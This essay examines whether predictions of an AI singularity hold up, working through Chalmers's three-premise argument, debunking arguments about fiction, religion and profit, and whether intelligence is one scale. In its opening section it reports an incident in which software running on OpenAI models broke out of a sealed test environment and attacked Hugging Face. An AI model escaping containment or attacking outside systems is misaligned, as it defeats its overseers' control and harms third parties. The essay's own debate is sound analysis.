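# Whether predictions of an AI singularity rest on a mistaken view of minds and inflated expectations

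## The prediction, its history and the objections to it

The singularity is a predicted point at which machine intelligence exceeds ours and improves itself too fast for people to foresee or control the result. It would come about through an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs better AI, which then designs still better AI, at a rising rate. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of the idea, lists among its defenders the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and a "nontrivial minority" of current AI researchers. Other critics say the prediction comes from science fiction and hubris, misunderstands what minds are, and expects far too much of AI.

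The word "singularity" returned to the news in July 2026. On the 22nd Elon Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity." Three days later Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Both remarks followed an embarrassing incident at OpenAI. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes how software running on two of the company's models broke out of a sealed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

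In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that none of these executives had defined the word, and he considered four definitions himself. If it means technology growing beyond human control, he argues that people can still switch the systems off, and that a person at OpenAI launched the test that ended at Hugging Face. If it means people merging with machines through brain implants, he says that has not happened. If it means the future has become impossible to foresee, he doubts that it has. If it means a machine far beyond any human expert, he finds the claim "laughable" because, by his count, current AI can manage at most two of the ten feats he had earlier picked as tests for a bet.

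Marcus's complaint is fair to the podcast remark but a little less fair to what Altman had written before. In a June 2025 essay, "The Gentle Singularity", Altman described a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI does the work that produces its own more capable successors. Shivam points out in *AI singularity explained* that Altman distinguished this from a system that updates its own code with no human involved. Fortune (2025) placed him among those who expect a slow "takeoff", the researchers' term for the onset of self-improvement. Marcus also relies on evidence that companies which boasted of replacing staff with AI are quietly hiring people again. That evidence bears on how useful AI is in ordinary jobs, but it tests none of his four definitions and has little to do with whether AI is building better AI.

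The executives also disagree with one another. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in May that humanity was only "in the foothills of the singularity", Shivam notes, while Jensen Huang of the chip-maker Nvidia had said in March that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had effectively arrived. AGI usually means a machine that does most intellectual work about as well as a capable human. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Huang also dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". His two claims are consistent, because a machine could reach AGI without setting off runaway improvement.

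### Three meanings of one word

The worry that machines will surpass humans is about as old as the computer. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, traces it to Alan Turing, who in 1951 thought it probable that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". The British statistician I. J. Good described how this could happen. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine is capable enough to start designing a better one, an "explosion" will occur.

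The famous version followed six years later in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine would design better machines than people can, those would design better ones still, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good thought this would more likely than not begin before 2000. He also guessed that the first such machine would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which describes what companies build today fairly well. The inference from "better at everything" to "better at design" is hard to fault, but it leaves open how much better each new machine would be than the last and how long each would take to build. Much of the later dispute is about those two quantities.

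Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, applied the word "singularity" to the prediction in 1983. John von Neumann had used it in conversation decades earlier, but apparently about ordinary technical progress. In mathematics, as *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) explains, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, usually because its value goes to infinity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) was more interested in the breakdown than the infinity, and called the event "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He argued by analogy that animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, humans adapt thousands of times faster because they can try things out in their heads, and a superhuman mind would open a similar gap over humans. He thought such a mind could come from computers, networks that "wake up", people closely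 coupled to machines, or biologically improved brains.

He was also unusually willing to say what failure would look like. If nobody managed to automate increasingly complex hardware design, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s, and the world would have very powerful machines but no runaway improvement.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil then popularized the word with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, but changed its meaning. He used it for a merger of people and machines, which he predicted would happen around 2045 and multiply human intelligence a billionfold.

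The word "singularity" covers three predictions. Runaway self-improvement concerns how machines get built, unpredictability concerns what people can foresee, and merger concerns human brains. The second and third could come true without the first. A great war could make the future just as hard to foresee without any clever machines, and implants could make people far cleverer without any machine designing its successor. The predictions also differ in how they could be checked. Bostrom, quoted in The Week, compared crossing into the singularity to gliding over the edge of a black hole, where everything still seems the same to the person falling. If he is right, people living through the change might have no way of telling. Self-improvement is easier to check, because people can look at who, or what, is doing the research.

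### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

The most careful statement of the runaway version is by the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, begins with three definitions. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. (The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who had heard the argument as a talk, complained in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, or IEET, that Chalmers refused to define these terms. The paper does.) The argument then runs:

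1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

It follows that superintelligence will exist before too long. "Before long" here means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so the argument allows much more time than most people who believe in the singularity do. Every line of the argument also includes the proviso "absent defeaters".

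Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and a close simulation would behave intelligently. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should manage it faster. John Searle and others object that a system could copy human behaviour and still understand nothing. Chalmers avoids this objection by measuring intelligence only by behaviour, arguing that machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

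Premise 2 depends on what he calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligence that its makers can easily improve to produce greater intelligence. Sexual reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because improving the act does not make the children more intelligent. Brain simulation isn't extendible either, since beyond some point a more faithful copy of a brain is no smarter. Programming, artificial evolution and machine learning do look extendible, because one can improve the program or the learning procedure and run it again. A critic who rejects the premise would have to hold that humans are at or near the upper limit of intelligence, or that our ability to build minds happens to stop at exactly our own level.

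Premise 3 makes Good's argument explicit. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time (10 per cent, then 5, then 2.5), intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it began. Chalmers concedes that diminishing returns of this kind may be the most serious structural obstacle. He replies that small differences in ability make large differences in output, and compares Turing, who helped give the world the computer, with an average person. This is thin support, because it compares two people at the birth of a field, while the question is whether gains shrink over dozens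 of generations.

Faster computers could accelerate the process. Suppose computers double in speed every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and infinitely many doublings would take four years in total. Physical limits rule out infinite speed, as Chalmers says, but they may allow a great deal of acceleration first. Speed alone might not achieve much, however. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

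Chalmers restates the argument without assuming that general intelligence exists. He starts with some ability G, such as programming. He assumes that people can build a system with more G than they have, and that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G. If the first machine has δ times our own G, with δ greater than 1, then the nth has at least δⁿ times our G. If enough G always brings some more of another ability H that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, then H also grows without limit. This version doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, but it depends on which abilities rise together in machines, which Chalmers admits is an open factual question.

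Chalmers counts something as a defeater only if it stops intelligent systems from using a real ability to create further intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a catastrophe or a shortage of energy or money. Prinz (2013), replying to him, thinks the most serious problem is of this sort, since human life may end before anyone builds such systems. Other defeaters are motives. People or the machines themselves may not want to continue, or may actively prevent others from continuing. Chalmers thinks motives are the most likely defeaters, and recent events support that guess. Shivam reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at the leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development. Diminishing returns are not a defeater, because they would instead make premise 3 false.

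### What present systems are

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, which are built with machine learning, one of the methods Chalmers thought extendible. Such a model is a neural network, in effect a very long calculation whose result depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In training, the network is given a stretch of text and outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts each weight slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. Developers repeat this over vast amounts of text, and often train the network further on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming.

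The weights stop changing when training ends, because using the model only means running the calculation forwards. Changing them takes another training run, which is expensive, and developers would have to test the altered model again. Riemer and Peter (2026) conclude in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI* that the model which broke into Hugging Face was identical afterwards and had learned nothing. That is right about the weights, but within a single task a model can still use whatever is in its input, including a record of its own earlier attempts.

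An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out tasks with many steps. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems.

Having weights that stay fixed while a model runs does not rule out a singularity, because Good's machine only had to design its successor. The present-day equivalent would be agents that write the code, prepare the data and run the experiments used to produce the next model.

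### Four claims inside one complaint

Sceptics usually present four separate claims as a single complaint, though any one of them could be true while the rest are false.

One objection is that the belief comes from novels, hubris, or the commercial interests of the people who spread it. If so, believers' confidence is poor evidence, and anyone who accepted the prediction on their word should stop accepting it. But the objection doesn't show that any of Chalmers's premises is false, so anyone with an independent reason to accept them still has that reason.

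The claim that the prediction misdescribes minds affects different premises depending on the version. If intelligence is not one quantity, "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" has no clear meaning, and all three premises need restating in terms of particular abilities. If human intelligence belongs to a brain together with its body, surroundings and culture, then improving an artificial brain on its own may yield neither AI nor AI+, which would weaken premises 1 and 2. If machines lack understanding or consciousness, premise 1 fails only for those who count these as part of intelligence, which Chalmers does not.

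A sceptic can grant that machines will match people, and even surpass the best of us, but deny that each generation will improve the next by enough, or quickly enough, to produce runaway growth. The objection is to premise 3 and the proportionality thesis on which it rests. If it is correct, there will be no intelligence explosion, though there may well be extremely capable machines.

The remaining claim is that people expect too much of the systems that exist now. Musk gave critics a new example in November 2026, when, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026), he wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived. Welcome to the Singularity." An Anthropic researcher had just announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, produced with the company's model Claude. The AI researcher Yann LeCun replied that there is still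 no car that drives itself in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice. If LeCun's side is right, Musk and Altman are wrong about the present, and forecasts that put the singularity a few years away lose much of their support. But this affects only the timing in premise 1, and "before long" allows centuries. Marcus grants that superintelligence may come some day, though most likely not this decade, so he can reject everything Altman said on the podcast and still accept Chalmers's conclusion.

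## Whether science-fiction origins, hubris and self-interest discredit the prediction

Many critics begin by asking why clever people came to expect a singularity, and answer that fiction, religious longing, self-importance or money led them to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a short version of this argument in *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?* (2015). He describes an urban legend as combining a little scientific plausibility ("in principle I guess it's possible!") with a punch line that makes people shudder ("We'd be ruled by robots!"). Famous converts such as Musk, Stephen Hawking and Chalmers, he adds, make people feel obliged to take the story seriously.

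The idea could well have spread that way. But a true and alarming idea would spread in the same way, and Dennett doesn't argue that any of Chalmers's premises is false. He worries about a nearer danger, that people will hand authority to "basically clueless machines". He grants that a machine may diagnose illness better than any doctor, and that whether it really thinks then doesn't matter. Chalmers takes a similar view when he measures intelligence by behaviour alone.

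### Cegłowski's case against the believers

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski went further in a talk he gave in Zagreb in October 2016 and published on his site, Idle Words, as *Superintelligence*. He was criticizing Bostrom's book of the same name, and he began with six premises he thought its argument needed. Thinking minds exist, so minds are possible. Brains are ordinary matter, so engineers could in principle copy what they do. Nothing in physics limits intelligence to the human level. Computers can still become much smaller and faster. An artificial mind would work at the speed of electronics, taking microseconds where a brain takes hours. It would also try to improve itself, whatever its goals.

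Cegłowski makes the first four premises sound reasonable. Several of his sharper objections are to the premises about speed and self-improvement. He argues that a mind may need years among people before it can do much, and that nobody can find the part of their own brain that is good at brain surgery, operate on it and repeat. He also distrusts people who "reach preposterous conclusions from a long chain of abstract reasoning". Probability partly supports him, since it gives good reason to be careful with any long argument, whoever makes it. If each of six independent premises has a 90 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six are true is only about 53 per cent. At 80 per cent each, it is about 26 per cent.

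The rest of Cegłowski's talk is about the people who predict superintelligence. He asks his audience to imagine visitors in funny robes who announce that a UFO will arrive in two years. Listeners can take what he calls the inside view and judge the arguments on their merits, or take the outside view, ignoring the arguments and noticing the robes, the remote compound and the habit of speaking in unison. He thinks believers in superintelligence also look bad from the outside. In his account, they multiply enormous numbers of future lives by tiny probabilities until no other problem seems worth anyone's time. They would rather design a godlike machine than deal with politics. They accept nanotechnology, immortality and the conquest of the galaxy along with superintelligence, and some of them seek power the way they imagine a superintelligence would.

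Much of Cegłowski's criticism concerns what the belief does to people, which doesn't show that the belief is false. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the dangers of advanced AI and so has a stake in the matter, answered him point by point in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017). The response compares his method to setting the budget for nuclear security by one's impression of the physicist Leó Szilárd's temperament. MIRI accepts that an idea's crankish appearance counts against it at first, but argues that people who have heard the arguments should judge the idea by those instead. In its view, someone betting on the Wright brothers needed to look at the engineering, because the long record of people who wrongly thought they could fly would have given the wrong answer.

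Cegłowski partly anticipated this reply. He calls himself "an incredibly persuadable person" and remembers driving home through Vermont, listening to late-night radio, and pulling over because he was convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him. Finding an argument convincing is weak evidence for someone so easily persuaded. It is sensible for such a person to judge the argument by the people who make it, though this is a bit lazy for someone who can check the steps. He and MIRI disagree about how far people should trust their own judgement of strange arguments, and the right answer will differ from reader to reader.

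Whether these origins and motives discredit the prediction also depends on what people can check. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers", fun to think about and "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* repeated the line in June 2026 without its last four words. Those words matter because in 2016 there was hardly any AI work on AI to observe, whereas people can now count how much of a research project agents carry out and see whether the next model is better. Readers today therefore have less excuse than his audience had for judging the prediction by appearances.

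### What fiction and religion explain

Vinge is the obvious example for anyone who traces the singularity to novels. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I* points out that even his 1993 paper cites a Greg Bear story as an example of a transformation that takes only hours. A more damaging objection is that such stories barely explain how a machine comes to have a mind. In Vinge's novella *True Names* (1981), the villain is a leftover piece of a government security program that "slowly grew" into a mind, which Vinge covers in a few paragraphs near the end. In *The Terminator*, the military computer Skynet simply "got smart". People who grew up on these stories might easily feel that machine minds emerge by themselves once computers are fast enough.

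The psychologist Steven Pinker said in 2008 that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. Nordmann (2008), in *Singular Simplicity*, suggested that people forget this because the story's "bold incredibility pushes aside incredulity". Both are right about imagination, but neither point applies to someone who has a reason to expect a singularity besides being able to picture it.

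In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) is open to the idea that machines could think. He accepts that physical computation can explain the brain's abilities, which is close to the view Chalmers uses to support his first premise. Pinker also argues that people who write AI dystopias project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. This may explain why so many people imagine machines seizing power, but it doesn't bear much on self-improvement, because a machine could design its successor without wanting to dominate anyone.

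It is hard to say how much fiction influenced the believers. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, argues that it has inspired generations of engineers and can also make certain ideas seem established whether or not they are valid. According to the New Statesman (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky, now among the best-known prophets of AI doom, found his early enthusiasm for superhuman intelligence in Vinge's work. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told Raskin in *Interview with Nate Soares* that a Vinge novel is probably among his favourite books, but that science fiction is "not a big part of my personality". An article in Lawfare traces the wider movement's ideas to a mixture of science fiction and analytic philosophy. Good had also published his argument well before *True Names* appeared.

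Critics who explain the prediction by religion have a better-documented case, at least for some believers. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports that many critics view the singularity as a religious idea, and repeats the mocking name "rapture of the nerds". Geraci, in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces the hope of transcendent machines and uploaded minds to Jewish and Christian beliefs about the end of the world. Geraci and Robinson say that Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec borrowed the structure of their predictions from those traditions. Cegłowski says the idea appeals because it lets an atheist have a god, by imagining that people will build one. Singler describes communities that deride religion and aim to perfect human reason, yet return to religious stories.

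The engineer Anthony Levandowski founded a church devoted to AI and closed it in 2021, donating its remaining $172,000 or so to a civil rights fund. The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* reports that he announced a relaunch in November 2023 and claimed a "couple thousand people" had joined him.

The comparison with religion fits Kurzweil's prediction much better than Good's, because Kurzweil offers an escape from death and Good doesn't promise anyone salvation. Even a close resemblance doesn't show whether the prediction is true. As MIRI observes, religion and medicine both promise to heal the sick. One has to look at their arguments and results to tell them apart.

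Selmer Bringsjord and two co-authors make a more precise charge, that believers are fideists, people who hold a belief on faith because neither logic nor observation supports it. They don't conclude that the singularity won't happen. Vinge replied that pure logic is little use outside mathematics, and that planners should instead consider several scenarios and watch for signs of each. His argument seems stronger. Chalmers's premises are uncertain, but he gives reasons for them, so a person can accept them without relying on faith. The charge does apply to anyone who announces a date and can't explain how they arrived at it.

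### What the companies gain

Money is a separate explanation, because an executive can promote an idea he doesn't believe. Grba thinks talk of superintelligence attracts funding to the AI industry, makes businessmen look like visionaries, and wins them influence over the rules they will have to follow. Large promises also make present harms look small. In *The Singularity Cult*, Horgan quotes Altman as saying that climate change will not be particularly difficult to address once people have a really powerful superintelligence.

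Warnings can also benefit the companies that issue them. Grba says leading companies often argue that nobody can trust every developer to build AGI safely, so governments should license only prominent firms with strong internal controls. Such a rule would shut out competitors while letting the firms that proposed it continue their work. He adds that if engineers say they are building something dangerous that they don't know how to make safe, people should question the engineers' judgement before admiring their conscience.

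Commercial self-interest is a good explanation for calls to slow AI development when the slowdown would apply only to others. It can also explain calls for everyone to slow down, since a general freeze would preserve the leader's lead. It is a poor explanation when the speaker would lose from the slowdown. In July 2026, researchers at leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing development. On the face of it, they were asking for something that could hurt their employers and perhaps their own pay. But asking governments to prepare is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work. A company would give far better evidence of sincerity by halting a profitable project while its rivals continued than by only calling for a rule.

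The way the money is spent may also point to sincere belief. Soft Machines' *The enduring appeal of superintelligence, superabundance, and eternal life*, a review of Adam Becker's book *More Everything Forever*, concludes that some of the world's richest men act on beliefs that are "frankly unhinged", and that these beliefs direct enormous spending. If so, the belief came before the spending. Sincere believers can still profit, and Liberal Currents' *Elon Musk's Artificial God* describes a substitute religion that also makes its believers richer.

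If a critic can explain AI executives' boasts, warnings and silence by the same profit motive, that motive doesn't help decide which of them to believe. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts how chief executives first claimed to be building superintelligence, then went quiet when the politics changed, without much changing their research. By July 2026 Musk and Altman were talking about the singularity again. The profit motive also doesn't explain the arguments of Good or Chalmers, who had no AI company to promote.

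### Testing the debunking argument

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument: it aims to show that a belief is unjustified because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. Spelled out, the critics' version runs:

1. People expect a singularity because of fiction, religious longing, vanity or money.
2. Those causes would have produced the expectation whether or not a singularity was coming.
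3. If a belief's causes would have produced it whether or not it was true, the fact that people hold it is no evidence for it.
4. So the fact that people expect a singularity is no evidence that one is coming.

Concluding that no singularity is coming merely because of where the prediction came from is the genetic fallacy. MIRI illustrates the mistake with two clowns, one who says that 2+2=4 and one who says that 2+2=5. Showing that a claim leads to a contradiction is a useful objection because it works only against the second clown, while making fun of clowns works equally well against both.

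Step 3 is sound as long as "no evidence" means that a person's belief in the prediction is not itself evidence for it. Someone who believes it for bad reasons may also know of good ones. The problem is that the first two steps may be true of some believers and false of others.

Suppose a 60-year-old forecaster who badly wants machines to cure ageing expects to live another 25 years, and predicts that the singularity will arrive in 20. If he would have said 20 even when the evidence pointed to 50 or 500, his date carries no information, and the debunking argument succeeds against it. Real cases are harder to prove. Kurzweil, who according to Cegłowski believes he will never die, would turn 97 in 2045, the year he set for his merger of people and machines. That is suspicious, but wanting something doesn't always make a person believe it. In IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum*, a 54-year-old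 writer with grey hair and a bad knee admits that he would love to believe in the singularity, but argues that the brain is far too complex for a computer to reproduce its consciousness soon. To show that wishes generally set the dates, a critic would have to compare many forecasters' dates with their ages.

Suppose a researcher times skilled people on a set of tasks, records which tasks each new AI model can complete, and extends the trend. She may have loved *The Terminator* and may work for an AI company, but if models had stopped improving, her trend line would have flattened and her forecast would have changed. Step 2 is therefore false of her measurements, so the debunking argument fails against them.

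Her motives could still affect which tasks she picks or which of several trends she publishes, but another researcher can check both. Her measurements also don't show that the trend will continue. If she says it will end in runaway growth, she is adding something like Chalmers's premise 3, which needs a separate argument.

Sceptics have motives too. In 1950 Turing described a "heads in the sand" objection to thinking machines, which holds that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines can't think. He thought the objection too insubstantial to need refuting and suggested consolation instead. He also suspected that intellectual people most want humans to be superior, because they value thinking most and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. Someone who denies that machines will surpass us because she can't bear the thought, or because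 she has built a career on scepticism, would deny it whether or not it were true.

Some sceptical remarks are as resistant to evidence as any prophecy. Shermer (2012), in *In the Year 9595*, predicted that the singularity is ten years away "and always will be". This is a joke, but nothing short of the singularity itself could count against it. First Things' *Singularity Watch* quotes a journalist who asked why he should doubt Kurzweil's promise of indefinite life and answered, "Because we all know it's wrong." He also complained of wild extrapolation and bad reasoning, and those complaints are worth checking, unlike the appeal to what everyone knows. Pinker's point about imagination also applies here, because being unable to picture a future is not evidence against it.

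Debunking can therefore reduce the weight of what people say, on either side, but only to zero. A reader who gives the singularity a 10 per cent chance should stay at 10 per cent after an executive announces that it is coming, if he was equally likely to say so whether or not it was true. If the speaker is instead a researcher who would be three times as likely to say so if it were true, the reader's odds should rise from 1:9 to 3:9, a probability of 25 per cent. If the reader then learns that the researcher was only repeating a novel, she should go back to 10 per cent. To go lower, she needs a reason to think a premise is false, such as evidence that the gains shrink with each generation of AI.

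## Whether intelligence is a single scale

The objection that intelligence is not a single quantity challenges Chalmers's premises themselves, unlike the debunking argument. The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised it in 2017 in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, an essay on his blog The Technium, and Riemer and Peter repeated it in 2026, denying that intelligence forms a single ladder. Kelly lists five assumptions behind the fear of superhuman AI and answers them with five "heresies".

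| What believers assume, according to Kelly | Kelly's counterclaim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| We will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like ours | Human minds aren't general-purpose, and AI minds won't be either |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thinking in other materials |
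| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence has a limit |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Kelly supports his first counterclaim with a comparison to evolution. Every living species has an equally long record of successful reproduction, so he says a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person. He thinks species can't be ranked on a single scale of intelligence either. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and nobody has a measure that ranks a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla.

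Kelly also argues that no single machine will do everything better than we do, because engineers have to trade one quality against another and a mind that does everything will lose to specialists. That is reasonable for designs with the same resources, but a later design can still beat an earlier one at everything. A modern small car is faster, safer and more economical than a Ford Model T, although its designers had to trade those qualities against each other. Unlike a human brain, a data centre doesn't have to fit in a skull or run on about 20 watts. Specialized machines could also work together, and a research group of them would be enough for an intelligence explosion.

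Kelly's other counterclaims matter less. If only something like brain tissue can think quite as we do, Chalmers's argument from brain simulation is weaker, but machine learning doesn't depend on copying a brain. If intelligence has a limit, it may be far above us, just as the speed of light is about 30 million times the speed of a sprinter. Kelly's point about progress is stronger. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back "thinkism", and replies that cells take time to grow and physicists need colliders. Such constraints could slow an intelligence explosion, whether or not intelligence is a single scale.

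Kelly is not entirely consistent about measurement. He writes that AI is "clearly not increasing exponentially now", a claim that is hard to support if there is no scale to measure it on. His list of possible minds also includes one "capable of creating a greater mind that can create a yet greater mind", which is more or less Good's ultraintelligent machine. He does concede that someone might discover a universal metric for intelligence, and that the chance of a singularity is greater than zero.

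### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) make a stronger case against a single scale in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are enormously many possible goals and environments, and there is no neutral way to sort them into kinds or decide how much each kind should count. One person could choose weights that give a system an intelligence of 3.56, while another could choose equally sensible weights and get a very different number.

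An example with invented scores shows how this happens. A system and a person each take tests of coding, mathematics and judgement:

| | Coding | Mathematics | Judgement | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | 95 | 90 | 30 | 71.7 | 55 |
| Person | 60 | 50 | 80 | 63.3 | 70 |

The system is more intelligent if coding, mathematics and judgement are weighted equally, and the person is more intelligent with the other weights. The person ranks higher whenever judgement gets more than about 43 per cent of the weight and coding and mathematics split the rest equally. Facts about the person and the system don't determine whether judgement should get that much.

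If the system's judgement score were 85 instead, it would lead on all three tests and come first under any set of non-negative weights. The weights would still affect the size of its lead, which would be 26.7 points with equal weights, 18 with the second set, and 5 if only judgement counted.

"Smarter than humans" has a clear meaning for a machine that beats people at everything, which is how Good defined his ultraintelligent machine. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote, requires a little less and covers any mind that far outperforms people in "virtually all domains of interest". The word "virtually" leaves some of the weighting problem unsolved, because somebody has to decide which failures are too minor to count.

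Chilson and Schwitzgebel call AI a "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. For example, a change to a photograph that is too slight for people to notice can make an image classifier, a program that labels pictures, get it wrong. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues suggest that such programs respond consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, which counts against critics' claim that these mistakes prove the classifier understands nothing. People also fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes from this that they lack general intelligence.

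Language models can beat the average person on IQ tests. In people, a high score may go with a broader set of abilities, but that link may not hold for machines, so the score alone doesn't show that a model has those other abilities.

By this standard, LeCun's point about self-driving cars is a good objection to the claim that machines are now better than us at everything, but it is weak evidence about whether they can do AI research.

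Chilson and Schwitzgebel also expect people to remain better than machines at some things for as long as machines are built differently from brains. This doesn't follow from intelligence having many dimensions. A pocket calculator is built very differently from a brain, yet people aren't better than it at any kind of long division.

### An explosion without a universal scale

The blogger Scott Alexander answers the objection by comparing intelligence with strength. In *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he says that the boxer Mike Tyson is stronger than his grandmother, meaning that Tyson would beat her at lifting weights, wrestling, gripping things and so on. Whether Tyson is stronger than Arnold Schwarzenegger may have no answer, since one might box better and the other lift more. We still use the word "strength" because the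 abilities it covers tend to go together. Alexander gives a correlation of 0.76 between the grip strength of people's two hands, and 0.72 between verbal and mathematics scores on the SAT, the American college entrance test, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation.

Alexander then imagines a box of steroids with a tight lid. Anyone strong enough to open it can take the steroids and become stronger, so a "strength explosion" doesn't require strength to have a mysterious essence. Similarly, AI that was better than us at designing chips could help us build more capable AI. Alexander says this makes an intelligence explosion coherent, without showing that it will happen. His box would give only one improvement. A runaway would need a long series of boxes, each with a tighter lid than the last and a dose strong enough to open the next. Chalmers's third premise depends on whether AI research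 is like that.

Chip design suggests a simpler reply, that an intelligence explosion requires machines to be better than people at only one activity, building AI. Good's argument already depended on this activity, and Chalmers restated his own in terms of a particular ability, such as programming. Once the job is specified, the weights are no longer a matter of taste, because they depend on how much each ability contributes to that job.

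An average can also miss how a job combines abilities. Suppose the original invented scores are percentage chances of getting each part of a research project right, that these chances are independent, and that the project succeeds only if all three parts go right. The system then succeeds about 26 per cent of the time (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.30) and the person 24 per cent. If the system does the coding and mathematics and the person supplies the judgement, they succeed 68 per cent of the time. In this example the system is much better at two parts of the work but still needs the person for the third. A critic can therefore accept that AI research is all that matters and still argue that one missing ability will hold it back.

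### How researchers get one number from many tests

Abilities can be distinct and still rise together. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a general factor, *g*, to explain this pattern. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) looked for a similar factor in AI by treating each model like a person taking a set of exams.

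He used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for the most variation among test-takers. If every pair of *k* tests has the same positive correlation *r*, that sum accounts for (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* of the variation. For five tests, the share is 20 per cent if the tests are uncorrelated and 77 per cent if every pair has a correlation of 0.71.

A single factor typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's test scores. For 19 language models on five benchmarks, Krakauer found that one factor explained 90 per cent. Some of that is an effect of time, because newer models are better than older ones at most things. Similarly, shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children of different ages because both increase as children grow. After Krakauer removed the trend over release dates, the share was still 77 per cent.

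Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 across categories. Other researchers have found two or three factors in language models' performance. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, such disagreements arise mainly because researchers test different sets of models and use benchmarks that cover too few kinds of task.

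Krakauer also reports that the common factor is weakening. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92 per cent for models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64 per cent for those released after September 2024, when models trained to reason at length arrived. He takes this as a sign that AI is not moving towards AGI, but acknowledges that the last group contains only four models, too few to confirm the change. The factor can also weaken even as all abilities improve, if they become less closely related. Average performance on the five-benchmark set rose from 59 per cent for the first group to 80 per cent for models from the following six months, while the factor's share fell from 92 to 77 per cent.

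A capability index puts models and benchmarks on the same scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, developed the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They give each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assume that

score = σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

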